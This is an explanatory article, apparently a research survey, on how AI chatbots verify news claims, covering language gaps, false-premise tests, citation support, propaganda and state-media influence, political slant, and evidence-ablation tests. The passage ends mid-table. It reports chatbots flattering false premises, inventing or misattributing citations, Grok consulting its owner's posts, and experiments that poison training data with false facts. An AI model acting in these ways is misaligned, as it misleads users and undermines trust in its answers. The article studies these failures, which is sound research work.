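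Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% in the other five languages. The models wrote fluent Hindi but often failed to find the Hindi article and used English pages instead. English Wikipedia was the most-cited site for Hindi questions, but it made up only 3.1% of those citations, which were spread across many sites. It also ranked in the top three in at least five of the six regions. The researchers sent every question from servers in the United States, which may have favored English pages.

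The citations suggest that chatbots often reach the right answer without the original report. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited it and GPT-5 almost never did. The researchers attribute much of this difference to how far each company respects the BBC's restrictions. Claude still answered nine in ten questions correctly, so other pages evidently contained the facts. A user who opened those pages could not always tell whether the reporting was independent or copied.

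### Questions with a false detail

The Stanford team also tested false-premise questions, which assume something untrue. Over four days, they changed one detail in each of 100 questions about US and Canadian news. For example, a BBC article had reported, citing the Center for Progressive Reform, that the White House had begun or completed 53% of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government. The altered question asked what percentage the Heritage Foundation had given. The options included 53% and a new sixth choice, "Insufficient information to answer".

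The four chatbots in this test had scored between 88% and 96% on the unaltered questions from the same days. The table shows how often each one, in its reasoning, flagged or corrected the false detail, and how often its final answer was right.

| Chatbot | Flagged the false detail | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
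| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, separates the ability to notice an error from the ability to answer correctly. The figures support this distinction, since Claude must have flagged the false detail but answered wrongly at least 32 times in 100, and Grok must have answered correctly without flagging it at least 11 times. According to Suzgun and colleagues, Grok's search often found the correct facts even when it did not detect that the question was misleading. Claude tended to detect the problem but then either fail to find the right information or choose a wrong option anyway.

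The scoring may have widened this gap. The paper defines a correct answer in one place as recovering the true facts and in another as abstaining, which here means choosing "insufficient information". A chatbot that found no Heritage Foundation figure could abstain without detecting that anyone had changed the question. One that correctly attributed the 53% to another group might still choose it because it was the only number in the list that matched a real report. In a normal conversation, that chatbot could explain the mix-up.

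For users, the warning about a false premise may matter more than the final answer. Suppose a chatbot never objects to a true premise and always shows the user its objections. GPT-5 failed to object to 64% of the false premises, so it would be about 1.6 times (1 ÷ 0.64) as likely to raise no objection when a premise is true as when it is false. A user who was 60% sure of the premise should become 70% sure if GPT-5 doesn't object. Gemini 3 Pro missed 20%, which gives a ratio of 5 and would justify being 88% sure.

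Suzgun and colleagues interpret these failures as a form of sycophancy, in which the model treats the user's facts as correct and then searches for material that fits them. A leading search term carries the same danger, but here the user may have no opinion and may only have misremembered a name. The researchers deliberately made the changes subtle and tested only English questions, so the figures show how the chatbots handle well-disguised errors, not how often they fail on everyday questions.

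### Whether the cited pages support the answer

A tool can find good pages and still add statements that none of them contain. Xu and colleagues split the AI Overviews they had collected into 98,020 individual claims and had a language model compare each claim with the text of the cited pages.

| Relation to the cited pages | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly supported | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won an Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
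| Supported in broader terms | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars would end at around 10:30 p.m. |
| Cited pages disagree | 1.4% | *Good Grief* came out in 2024 (one page gave 2023) |
| Contradicted | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon (the page described a flyby) |
| Not mentioned | 7.0% | Coachella tickets are available on AXS |

The last three rows add up to 11.0%, or about one claim in nine. The average overview contained about 13 claims, so one or two would have lacked proper support, although 41.9% of overviews had no such claims. Human reviewers checked 100 of the model's judgements and agreed with 98.

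The true rate is probably lower than 11%. The researchers did not read cited pages on social media or YouTube. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also changed between when Google wrote an overview and when the researchers saved its sources. Google responded that overviews sometimes draw on multiple pages, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). That would not explain most of the failures, because the study compared each claim with all the pages an overview cited.

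Overviews about health did better than average, with 94.8% of claims supported. But support means only that a cited page contains the claim, and the page may be wrong. An overview could also leave out something important even if every claim in it is supported. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) mentions an audit of questions about pregnancy and baby care in which the vast majority of AI Overviews omitted basic medical safeguards.

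*Answer Bubbles* measured how much of an answer each cited page supports. The researchers split answers to 1,100 queries per system into single statements. A second model estimated the probability that some passage in each source supported each statement, and the researchers averaged these probabilities to give each source a coverage score. The average score was 0.50 for GPT-4o mini with search and 0.45 for AI Overviews, meaning that a typical cited page supported roughly half of the answer.

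A measure of unevenness shows whether an answer leans on some of its sources more than others. If an answer has K sources, pₖ is the coverage score of source k and p̄ is the average score, then:

unevenness = (1 ÷ K) × the sum of |pₖ − p̄| over all K sources

If three sources score 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, their average is 0.5, their distances from it are 0.3, 0 and 0.3, and the unevenness is the average of those distances, 0.2. The measured unevenness was close to this, averaging 0.16 for GPT-4o mini and 0.18 for AI Overviews. The small difference between the systems disappeared when the researchers compared them on the same queries.

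Wikipedia contributed more than its share in both systems. In AI Overviews, pages from social media and forums scored 22 points below the other sources cited beside them. Ignoring a forum post may be sensible, but listing it still makes the answer look more broadly supported than it is. The researchers also found that summaries underused short pages, but most of that effect disappeared when they averaged over all of a page's passages instead of taking only the best one.

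Summaries can also leave out uncertainty expressed in a source. Tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" made up 2.5% of GPT-4o mini's answers from memory, 1.5% of its answers with search and 1.0% of AI Overviews. Confident words such as "always" and "never" also became rarer, falling from 1.0% to 0.7% with search and 0.5% in AI Overviews, although the researchers say that confident language survived. Confident words fell by a smaller proportion than tentative ones, so the ratio of confident to tentative words rose from 0.39 to 0.49 in both search systems.

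Some of that lost caution may be justified, since a search can settle a doubt. The comparison was with the model's answers from memory, not with the wording of the cited pages, so it cannot show that the summaries sounded more certain than their sources. A user still has to open a medical page to see whether it said that a treatment works or that it may work.

### Citations added after the answer

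The discussion so far has assumed that the tool searches before it answers, but a model can also settle on an answer first and then look for sources. The links may then be real and relevant, but they are weak evidence because the tool chose them for agreeing with its answer. Suppose it can find an agreeing page for 95% of its correct verdicts and 90% of its wrong ones. The likelihood ratio of finding such a page is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, so finding one should barely change a reader's confidence in the verdict. The finished answer looks the same whichever order the tool followed.

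In *An Empirical Analysis of LLMs for Countering Misinformation*, Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025) tested an extreme version of this with three small models that had no web search. They gave the models 12 political statements, told them whether each was true or false, and asked them to prove or disprove it with headlines from ten news organizations. One false statement was that electric and hybrid vehicles make up 30% of all cars on US roads. Each model answered 160 times per statement.

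The researchers then searched for the headlines in a news database. They found nothing similar for 3,990 of the 4,096 complete citations from GPT-4o mini, 322 of the 344 from Gemini 1.5 Flash and 1,795 of the 1,805 from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Gemini gave far fewer complete citations because it usually left out the source or the headline, which is arguably the more honest response. The database returned only ten results at a time, so the search may have missed some real articles, but hardly enough to explain why more than 93% of each model's citations had no match.

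Current AI tools with web search can link to real pages, so invented headlines should be less of a problem. It is harder to notice when a real page does not contain the claim it is cited for, which Xu and colleagues found in 7% of cases. The model could have drawn some of those claims from memory and added the links for the rest of the answer, but the study did not examine how Google's system produced the claims.

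### When false pages outnumber reliable ones

Researchers call a topic a data void when there is little good material about it to find. An invented story often creates a data void because it contains names that few other pages mention. Lawfare gives the example of the Vuni Palace hotel and casino in Cyprus, which false stories say Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelenskyy bought with stolen Western aid. Anyone who checks the story will probably search for the hotel by name, and the results will include sites that spread the story.

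Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, has found in a working paper that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are common and reliable ones are scarce. NPR's report on the paper doesn't say how large the effect is, but its direction fits how retrieval works. If nine of the ten pages a search returns repeat a false story, a model that gives each page equal weight will repeat it too, even if all nine copied it from one source.

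Propagandists can produce those copies deliberately. Miller's *AI Manipulation* summarizes a 2026 report for the think tank Demos on the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian influence operation under sanctions. The researchers collected 3,000 responses from five AI models about the operation's material. In 16.6% of responses, the model did what the operation intended, and in another 30.9% it discussed the claims without warning that the source was sanctioned or illegitimate. The responses cited the operation's content through 437 different links. By Goldman's test, those links together provide about as much evidence as a single link, since the sites would have repeated the story whether or not it was true.

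A model may also cite the operation itself as a source. Euronews (2026) reports that the French model Mistral Small 3.2 supported a claim about Zelenskyy's supposed cryptocurrency business and cited a months-long investigation that the foundation said it had carried out. Other sites imitate real newspapers, and Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that chatbots sometimes confused established publications with Russian lookalikes.

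These tests used claims that propagandists had already spread, so they provide little evidence about ordinary questions. The results vary widely even on such claims. Al Jazeera's *Is Russia really 'grooming' Western AI?* describes an audit in which chatbots made false claims in 5% of responses, compared with the 33% that the monitoring company NewsGuard had reported. In the audit, 8% of responses referred to the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, and most of those did so to debunk it. The references clustered in topics that mainstream outlets had barely covered, which fits Wack's finding.

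A single fact-check may be enough to help a model reject a false story. *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* examined 2,268 responses from four models to 63 fabrications. The models rejected 93% of the stories that a certified fact-checking organization had debunked and 76% of the others. Fact-checkers tend to choose prominent stories, which other outlets may also have corrected, so the fact-checks may not explain the whole gap. The models repeated only 3% of the fabrications outright, but in 16% of responses they left the user unable to tell whether the story was true.

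AI search can sometimes fill a void by looking in other languages. Caulfield told NPR that a chatbot had found the only debunking of one conspiracy theory, which was in Turkish, and summarized it in English. Few people would have found that page with an ordinary English search. The Hindi results show that this can fail when the best source is a local article the search doesn't find.

### Pages written by AI

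A retrieved page may itself have been written by a language model. Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that the developer of Grok generates with its own models, is a prominent example. If Grok cites it, the cited article can repeat what Grok would have said without searching. The article may still be accurate, but the user would have to follow its references to find out what it adds.

The citation audits do not show how common this is. In Xu and colleagues' data, Wikipedia was the second most cited site in AI Overviews, and Grokipedia was not in the top five. But 56% of the sites in that study appeared only once in 40 days, and a top-five list leaves them out. The study, *Answer Bubbles* and the Stanford audit all recorded which sites the tools cited, but did not sort the pages by whether a person or a model had written them.

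Some of the text that AI search can find is itself written by AI. Suzgun and colleagues cite an audit of 1,500 American newspapers in which about 9% of new articles were partly or wholly AI-generated, usually without disclosure. Searches on new topics seem especially likely to turn up such text. In *The AI Slop Loop*, the search specialist Lily Ray describes looking for information about an update to Google's ranking system in March 2026. Google was still rolling it out, but there were already several AI-generated articles about the supposed winners and losers, and they named no websites.

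Some reference pages may exist mainly to influence chatbots. Bloomberg's *Russia's Wiki Warfare Tries to Distort Reality* describes leaked plans by the Social Design Agency, a private Russian company, for a network of Wikipedia-style sites, media outlets and fake think tanks. The plans do not establish that chatbots used the sites.

False information can also pass from a chatbot into a source that looks independent. SEE Check interviewed Osmanović Thunström, a researcher who invented a disease to see whether AI systems would accept it. They did, and a real medical paper also cited the disease as genuine. After that, anyone who asked an AI tool about the disease could have received a scientific reference for it.

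## Where a model's prior beliefs come from

When a search finds nothing useful, or the tool never runs one, the verdict comes from the model's prior beliefs. Those beliefs start with the text the model learned from. The developer's later training, the instructions a company gives its chatbot and national rules on content can all change the model's answers.

### Repetition in the training text

Models learn falsehoods from repetition, just as they learn facts. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, gave eight downloadable models extra training that included 1,000 false statements about each chosen country, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". They then compared the probabilities each model gave the true and false capitals. The false capital scored higher in 95.8% to 100% of tests, depending on the model. The test compared only those two answers, so a model might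 write the false capital less often than these figures suggest.

The same models mostly used the correct fact when it came up indirectly. The researchers built a game with eight city cards. A model answered seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether France's capital was one of four named cities, and a fixed rule picked the card that best fitted its answers. After training on false statements, the smallest model's answers led to the false capital in 21.3% of games, and the other seven models' answers did so in 2.7% to 13.4%. The smallest model's figure was 6.9% after matching training on true statements.

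After 500 false statements per country, the smallest model still ranked the true capital first in 15 of 33 cases when asked directly. Yet 26 of the 63 games in which its choice switched from the true capital to the false one came from those 15 cases. Asking a model one direct question is therefore an unreliable way to find out what it has absorbed.

Tian and Rizoiu also used a real rumour from Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, when Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had taken legal action against 183 people but had charged only 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers trained a model on the posts, on corrected versions or on neutral text, then asked it for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires.

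The model asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers after training on the false posts, 3 of 36 after the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Most of the prompts did not mention arson. The wording of the posts mattered more than the number they gave, since the model learned the arrest story even from versions with the correct figure of 24. Someone who had seen the posts and asked this model for a briefing could have read the rumour again, without the Facebook page that might have made them suspicious.

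The false posts made up 1.76% of the extra training text, a far larger share than a single rumour could normally reach in a web-sized collection. A government that directs a country's press can produce text on that scale.

### State media and the language of the question

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, traced government-directed text from China's press into AI answers. They started with 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from an app that teaches official ideology. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of training text, for long passages with overlapping wording.

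About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total, roughly 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3.28% to 23.98% matched, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so most copies had lost the label that would let a reader, or a developer filtering the data, identify the source.

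Companies don't publish their training data, so the researchers tested commercial models for memorized text. They supplied the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media, and the models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. That rate was at least as high as their rate for common phrases from the Chinese web.

The best evidence that such text changes a model's answers comes from an experiment with Llama 2 13b, a downloadable model that had seen little Chinese. The researchers further trained separate copies of it on scripted news, on other state-controlled news with similar topics and dates, or on ordinary Chinese web pages. When prompted in Chinese about China's government, a copy trained on only 6,400 scripted articles gave a more favourable answer than the original almost 80% of the time. The other two collections had weaker effects. The original model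 answered that China was an autocracy, while a copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles called it a democratic country.

If commercial models have absorbed the same material, their answers should be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English. In a test of GPT-3.5, nine research assistants compared unlabelled pairs of answers, both translated into the same language. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time. For questions not about China, the figure was about 50%, the rate expected by chance. The pattern also appeared with questions real users had asked.

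The final study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their language. The less free a country's media, the more favourable the models tended to be to its government in the local language than in English. Where the press was freest, answers in the two languages were similar, or slightly more critical in the local one. This is a correlation, and text in a country's language may be favourable to its government for reasons other than state control. The Llama experiment makes state control a more likely explanation, though Waight and colleagues say they can't know how closely it imitates commercial training. They repeated the memorization, China and cross-country studies on the newest models available at publication and got similar results.

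The study did not score accuracy, and a favourable answer may still be true. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports a direct test of false claims by NewsGuard. Eleven chatbots repeated pro-China falsehoods in 33% of answers in Mandarin and 24% in English. When asked in English about a supposed petition by millions of Taiwanese to impeach their president, Mistral's chatbot found no credible evidence for it. When asked in Mandarin, it said the petition was real and cited the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

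That citation shows why the audit can't isolate the models' prior beliefs. Many of these chatbots search the web, and a Mandarin query returns Mandarin pages, so both their training and their search results may have favoured the claim. A few answers can also change the comparisons between individual chatbots. Meta's rate rose from 10% in English to 25% in Mandarin, but with 20 ordinary questions in each language, that is a difference of three answers.

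### When the prior is a stored fact-check

Training text also contains corrections. *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* suggests that these partly explain why models did better on fabrications that fact-checkers had debunked. The models repeated specific vocabulary from a published correction when the correction had appeared early enough for them to learn from it. Fact-checkers' tendency to choose prominent stories does not easily explain this repetition, although the analysis was exploratory. Morgan Wack told NPR about similar results, in which fact-checks that entered the training data could greatly improve a model's answers.

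In these cases, the model's prior belief is the stored conclusion of a fact-check done by a person. A user who has never seen that fact-check gains real evidence from hearing its conclusion.

Older claims are not always easier. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) compared claims from before and after each model's training cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. Llama 3.1 8B judged 63% of the earlier claims correctly and 69% of the later ones, while the larger 70B version scored around 55% on both. The two sets may have differed in difficulty, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model has learned the correction to every old rumour, since it may have learned the rumour better than the correction.

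### Later training and political slant

Once a model can write fluent text, its developer trains it to prefer some answers over others. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes rewarding responses that fit written character traits. One trait is trying to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. When a user checks a contested claim, the answer therefore reflects the company's judgement about which questions deserve two sides. Giving two sides is reasonable when the question is whether taxes should rise, but it could mislead a user who asks whether a particular tax cut increased revenue, if the evidence mostly points one way.

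Companies have begun to publish their own measurements of political slant, under some pressure. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic released its results as the Trump administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI". Anthropic gave six models 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one request for each side of a healthcare dispute, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge whether the two responses to each pair were equally helpful and thorough.

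OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, with five on each of 100 topics, worded from liberal to conservative. Another model scored the answers for faults such as covering only one side or stating political opinions as the answering model's own. GPT-5 scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier models. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most ChatGPT responses presumably have nothing to do with politics, so the figure is little help in judging the ones that do.

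A Washington Post test from June 2026 had less reassuring results. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of answers and DeepSeek's V4 Pro did so in 70%. The table compares the Post's results with Anthropic's for the companies in both tests.

| Company | Even-handed, Anthropic's test (2025) | Only left-leaning arguments, Post's test (2026) |
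|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 97% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 7% |
| xAI | Grok 4, 96% | Grok 4.3, 40% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1, 95% | Claude Opus 4.8, 43% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5, 89% | GPT-5.5, 80% |

Both tests rank the companies in the same order, though the top three are nearly tied in Anthropic's test and the Post tested newer models. The size of the problem looks very different because the tests asked for different things. A model can write equally good essays for both sides on request and still choose one side when asked for its view. The Post also limited answers to 30 words, as AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* notes, which leaves little room for a second argument.

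Researchers disagree about whether slant is a fixed property of a model. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Chatterjee (2026) gave eight models 300 variations of the Political Compass, a quiz that places people on an economic and a social axis. Most models leaned left and libertarian on average, but their positions shifted considerably with the instructions, language and answer format. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall instead asked more than 10,000 Americans to rate answers from 24 models. On 18 of 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models as leaning left, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. These ratings measure perceived slant, and readers may also see a slant in an accurate answer they dislike.

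Political bias matters for an AI check mainly if the model makes more mistakes in one side's favour. Suppose it returns "true" for 90% of true claims, but also for 20% of false claims that suit the left and 10% of false claims that suit the right. A "true" verdict would then have a likelihood ratio of 4.5 for claims that suit the left and 9 for claims that suit the right. None of these tests measured those rates, so a user can't work out from a left-leaning score how much to discount a verdict.

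*Polistemics* (2026) comes closer, because it tested models as sources of information about German and Dutch parties. When the models had good information, the scores for German parties were all between 94% and 99%. The gaps between parties grew when the information was incomplete or contradictory. In the worst case, with no information, the model Qwen scored 28 points lower on the left-wing party Die Linke than on the others. Most of the differences came from how well models conveyed uncertainty and kept to the material, and few came from open partiality. A slant may therefore do the most damage when evidence is thin, which is also when people most want a check.

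### Instructions from the operator

The company that runs a chatbot usually gives it a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's question. Anthropic found that the system prompt can substantially change how even-handed a model is. Businesses that build on Claude may configure it to reflect their own values, within Anthropic's usage policy. Two websites could therefore return different verdicts from the same model, and the user may not know what instructions the model received on either site.

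Operators do not always get the political slant they want. The right-wing platform Gab says it built its chatbot Arya with "conservative principles", but in the Post's test Arya gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. The Decoder suggests that Grok may also be hard to steer, because it probably learned from much the same data as its competitors. But on trans rights, Grok gave only right-leaning arguments, which matched the public position of its owner, Elon Musk. The Decoder takes this as a sign of deliberate intervention.

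An earlier episode shows how such a match can arise without a direct instruction. In July 2025, users asked Grok 4 which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and told it to answer in one word. Before answering, it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject. Simon Willison reproduced the behaviour and found no instruction in the system prompt to consult Musk. His best guess was that Grok looked for Musk's opinion when asked for its own because it could identify xAI as its builder and Musk as xAI's owner. xAI gave a similar explanation a few days later and changed the prompt.

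Grok ran a search in this case, so its answer appeared to come from retrieval, but it chose the source out of a habit learned in training. A user who followed Musk on X would have heard the same opinion twice, the second time as the judgement of an AI tool.

### National rules and refusals

Chinese developers also work under state censorship. NewsGuard's August 2026 audit tested seven Chinese chatbots and ten Western ones on ten pro-China falsehoods. In *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail*, Lin and Blachez (2026) report that the Chinese chatbots failed to debunk the falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for the Western ones. They attribute the gap mainly to refusals, which the audit counted as failures.

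Mediaweek's *Study* (2026) gives the refusal rates, which make it possible to separate the two kinds of failure.

| Chatbots | Failed to debunk | Refused to answer | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 53% | 24% | 29% |
| Western | 24% | 0.5% | 23.5% |

Refusals account for 23.5 points of the 29-point gap between the two groups. The rates of other failures, mostly false answers, look similar in the table, but the Chinese chatbots answered fewer questions. Of the questions they answered, the Chinese chatbots failed about 38% in these other ways, and the Western ones about 24%. DeepSeek, for example, falsely confirmed that China had blockaded four major Taiwanese ports during a military exercise in December 2025.

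A false answer repeats the propaganda to a user who may have come to check it. A refusal triggered by the topic gives the user no evidence either way, because it is equally likely whether the claim is true or false (a likelihood ratio of 1). A model that abstains, by contrast, has weighed the evidence and found it insufficient. Refusals can still distort a comparison if they protect only one side. *Poli-Bias* (2026) tested how models treat countries in conflict. Two Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba rejected a question's premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3% and 14.2% of pairs, while no other model exceeded 2.8%. The study doesn't establish that Chinese rules were the cause.

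Asking in another language may not get around such rules. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes more than 100 prompts to DeepSeek, Baidu's Ernie and Alibaba's Qwen. The chatbots gave almost the same refusals and official positions in English, French and Japanese as in Mandarin. Censorship built into a chatbot would have this effect, whereas the slant that Western models pick up from Chinese text is strongest in Chinese. The distinction is not absolute, since DeepSeek repeated falsehoods more often in Mandarin than in English in NewsGuard's July audit.

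### Verification as state power

Asmolov argues that governments increasingly treat control over AI as a way to control what counts as true. Asmolov connects AI sovereignty, a state's control over the models, data and computing infrastructure within its borders, with epistemic sovereignty, the authority to decide what a political community accepts as knowledge. Once a national model does the fact-checking, whoever controls the model also holds much of that authority.

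Asmolov's main example is Russia, which already sponsors the Global Fact-Checking Network. The network borrows the methods and vocabulary of fact-checking to defend official accounts of events. The BRICS countries, a group that includes Russia and China, have called for sovereign national models, and the Russian government has begun drafting a ban on Western ones such as ChatGPT and Claude. There is little evidence that state fact-checkers already rely on national AI. Asmolov quotes the head of the state news agency TASS saying the network uses AI to identify false information, but treats this as a statement of intent.

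If such a system worked as planned, a Russian user could read a claim in a state newspaper, look it up with a state fact-checker and ask a national chatbot. All three would agree, like Goldman's guru and followers, but the fact-checker and the chatbot would add no independent evidence. A foreign chatbot might not help either. Asmolov cites journalists' tests in which Russian models censored Chinese domestic politics and Chinese models restricted discussion of Russian politics. A ban on Western models would remove a better alternative, at least for questions in English, since the chatbots that NPR tested debunked about three-quarters of Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods.

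Asmolov worries that democracies may also build national models with their own assumptions and reach verdicts that other countries' systems contradict. Asmolov proposes that answers separate verifiable facts, disputed interpretations and the assumptions behind them, but acknowledges that this is largely untested. Somebody would also have to decide which category each claim belongs in, and a government that controlled the model could label an inconvenient fact as disputed.

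## Whether the verdict follows the evidence or the prior

Even when a search returns good pages, the verdict may still come from what the model learned in training. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a Llama model checking whether Queen is a British rock band formed in London. The model reads a numbered list of sentences, returns "supported" and cites sentence 1, which supports the claim. When the researchers delete sentence 1, the model still returns "supported" but cites sentence 7, which doesn't support the claim.

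The first answer had a correct verdict and an accurate citation, but a user could not tell whether the model would have given the same verdict without the cited sentence. To find out, researchers have to give the model evidence that contradicts its prior, or remove the evidence.

### Contradicting the prior

*Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* introduces a test called PAVE (Prior-Aware Verifier Evaluation). The researchers took thousands of claims with known answers, from collections that include PolitiFact and Snopes, and asked seven models for a verdict on each claim several times without evidence. They called a model confident about a claim if it gave the same verdict every time, and uncertain if its verdicts varied. They also recorded whether the verdict was right, which gives four possible starting states.

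Each model then judged the claim again with evidence that contradicted its first verdict. Models that had been wrong received accurate evidence, while those that had been right received false evidence, which GPT-4o had produced by changing a key detail in the real evidence or reversing its meaning. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-V3, the model that did best.

| Verdict without evidence | Share of claims | Evidence added | Right verdict afterwards |
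|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 61% | False | 72% |
| Uncertain and right | 3% | False | 44% |
| Confident and wrong | 32% | Accurate | 41% |
| Uncertain and wrong | 4% | Accurate | 67% |

The correction rate is the share of wrong verdicts that a model corrects after reading accurate evidence. The persistence rate is the share of right verdicts that it keeps after reading false evidence. Confidence made DeepSeek-V3 more likely to keep its verdict in both situations, whether that verdict was right or wrong. On about a fifth of all claims, the model started out wrong and stayed wrong after reading accurate evidence.

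PAVE combines the two rates into one number:

Margin = correction rate + persistence rate − 1

A model that always followed the evidence would correct every wrong verdict and abandon every right one, and so have a Margin of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. A model that always ignored the evidence would also score 0 (0 + 1 − 1), as would one that chose at random (0.5 + 0.5 − 1). A model scores above 0 only if it responds more to accurate evidence than to false evidence.

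DeepSeek-V3's Margin was 0.4075 + 0.7170 − 1 = 0.1245 when it was confident and 0.6699 + 0.4405 − 1 = 0.1104 when it was uncertain. Its published score is the sum of the two, +0.235. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored +0.085 and Phi-4 almost exactly 0. The other four models had negative scores: Qwen3-32B at −0.115, Mistral-7B at −0.190, GPT-4o mini at −0.521 and Llama3-8B at −0.661.

Adding the two Margins gives uncertain claims as a group the same weight as confident ones, although DeepSeek-V3 was uncertain about only 7% of claims. If every claim counts equally, the study's figures give a Margin of about +0.14 for DeepSeek-V3 and −0.36 for Llama3-8B, which still rank highest and lowest.

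A negative Margin means that false evidence made right verdicts wrong more often than accurate evidence corrected wrong ones. This may partly reflect how the researchers built the test. GPT-4o may have contradicted the claims more bluntly than real articles support them, and reversing a claim's meaning misled most models more than changing a detail did. The claims a model gets wrong from memory are also probably harder to judge. The study left out claims on which a model abstained, so it can't show how often a model would have done so.

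Ordinary accuracy scores don't show these differences. Without evidence, Qwen3-32B judged 88% of claims correctly and DeepSeek-V3 judged 64% correctly. After seeing false evidence, each judged only about 45% of all claims correctly. Someone who chose Qwen3-32B for its higher accuracy from memory would have gained nothing when a search returned false evidence.

PAVE also included 3,995 claims about events after the models' training, all of which the models had got wrong without evidence. Given accurate evidence, Llama3-8B corrected 95% of its confident errors on these claims, compared with 31% on the older claims. Phi-4 corrected only 24%. But all the new claims were true, so a model that answered "true" whenever it received a document would have scored 100%. Llama3-8B's high score may come more from a readiness to agree than from careful reading.

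Most of the seven models are small, and all are older than the best models of late 2026. Size seems to matter, since in the Llama 3 family the version with 70 billion parameters reached a Margin of 0.50, while the versions with 1 billion and 3 billion had negative Margins.

### Choosing the steadier source

The PAVE researchers also tried to improve verdicts without retraining the models. They asked a model about each claim several times from memory and several times with the evidence, then used whichever source gave more consistent answers.

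Each time, the method records p, the probability the model gives to "true". It measures uncertainty with entropy, which is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when p is 50%:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The instability of a source is the entropy of the average p minus the average of the separate entropies. Suppose a model gives 0.9 twice from memory. The average is 0.9, both entropies are 0.47, and the instability is 0.47 − 0.47 = 0. With the evidence, it gives 0.9 once and 0.1 once. The average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1, so the instability is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53. The method keeps the verdict from memory when the instability of memory is lower than that of the evidence by a set threshold, between 0.06 and 0.08. Otherwise, it uses the verdict based on the evidence.

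The researchers tested the method with accurate evidence and with false evidence, and averaged the two accuracies. A model that always followed the evidence would score about 50% on this measure. The new method scored between 57% and 63% on six models and beat the alternatives on four of them. Its lead was 6.6 points for Mistral-7B but only 0.14 points for GPT-4o mini. The gains are modest because a confidently wrong prior is also very steady, so the method will tend to keep it.

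### Taking the evidence away

Deng and colleagues tested models by removing evidence instead of falsifying it. A model reads a claim and a set of sentences, returns a verdict and lists the sentences it relied on. The researchers delete those sentences and ask again. They repeat this for four rounds, each time deleting the sentences the model last cited. A model that depends on its evidence should answer "not enough information" after the first round.

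The researchers used only claims whose correct label was "supported" or "refuted". After a deletion, a model that still gives that label scores as accurate, so here a fall in accuracy is a good sign. If a₀ is the accuracy with all the sentences and a₁ to a₄ are the accuracies after each round, the three measures are:

- immediate sensitivity = 1 − a₁ ÷ a₀
- end-state retention = 1 − a₄ ÷ a₀
- ideal offset = 1 − (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄) ÷ 4

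Immediate sensitivity is the share of the initial accuracy lost after the first deletion, and end-state retention is the share lost by the end. Ideal offset averages over all four rounds. Higher scores are better on all three, despite the name "retention". For example, if accuracy starts at 80% and falls to 40%, 20%, 10% and 10%, immediate sensitivity is 50%, end-state retention is 87.5% and ideal offset is 80%.

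The researchers used four collections of claims: FEVER (general knowledge from Wikipedia), SciFact (science), Climate-FEVER (climate) and Check-COVID (the pandemic). The table gives immediate sensitivity as a percentage.

| Claims | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Qwen 2.5 32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 55 | 75 | 67 | 44 |
| SciFact | 63 | 76 | 74 | 48 |
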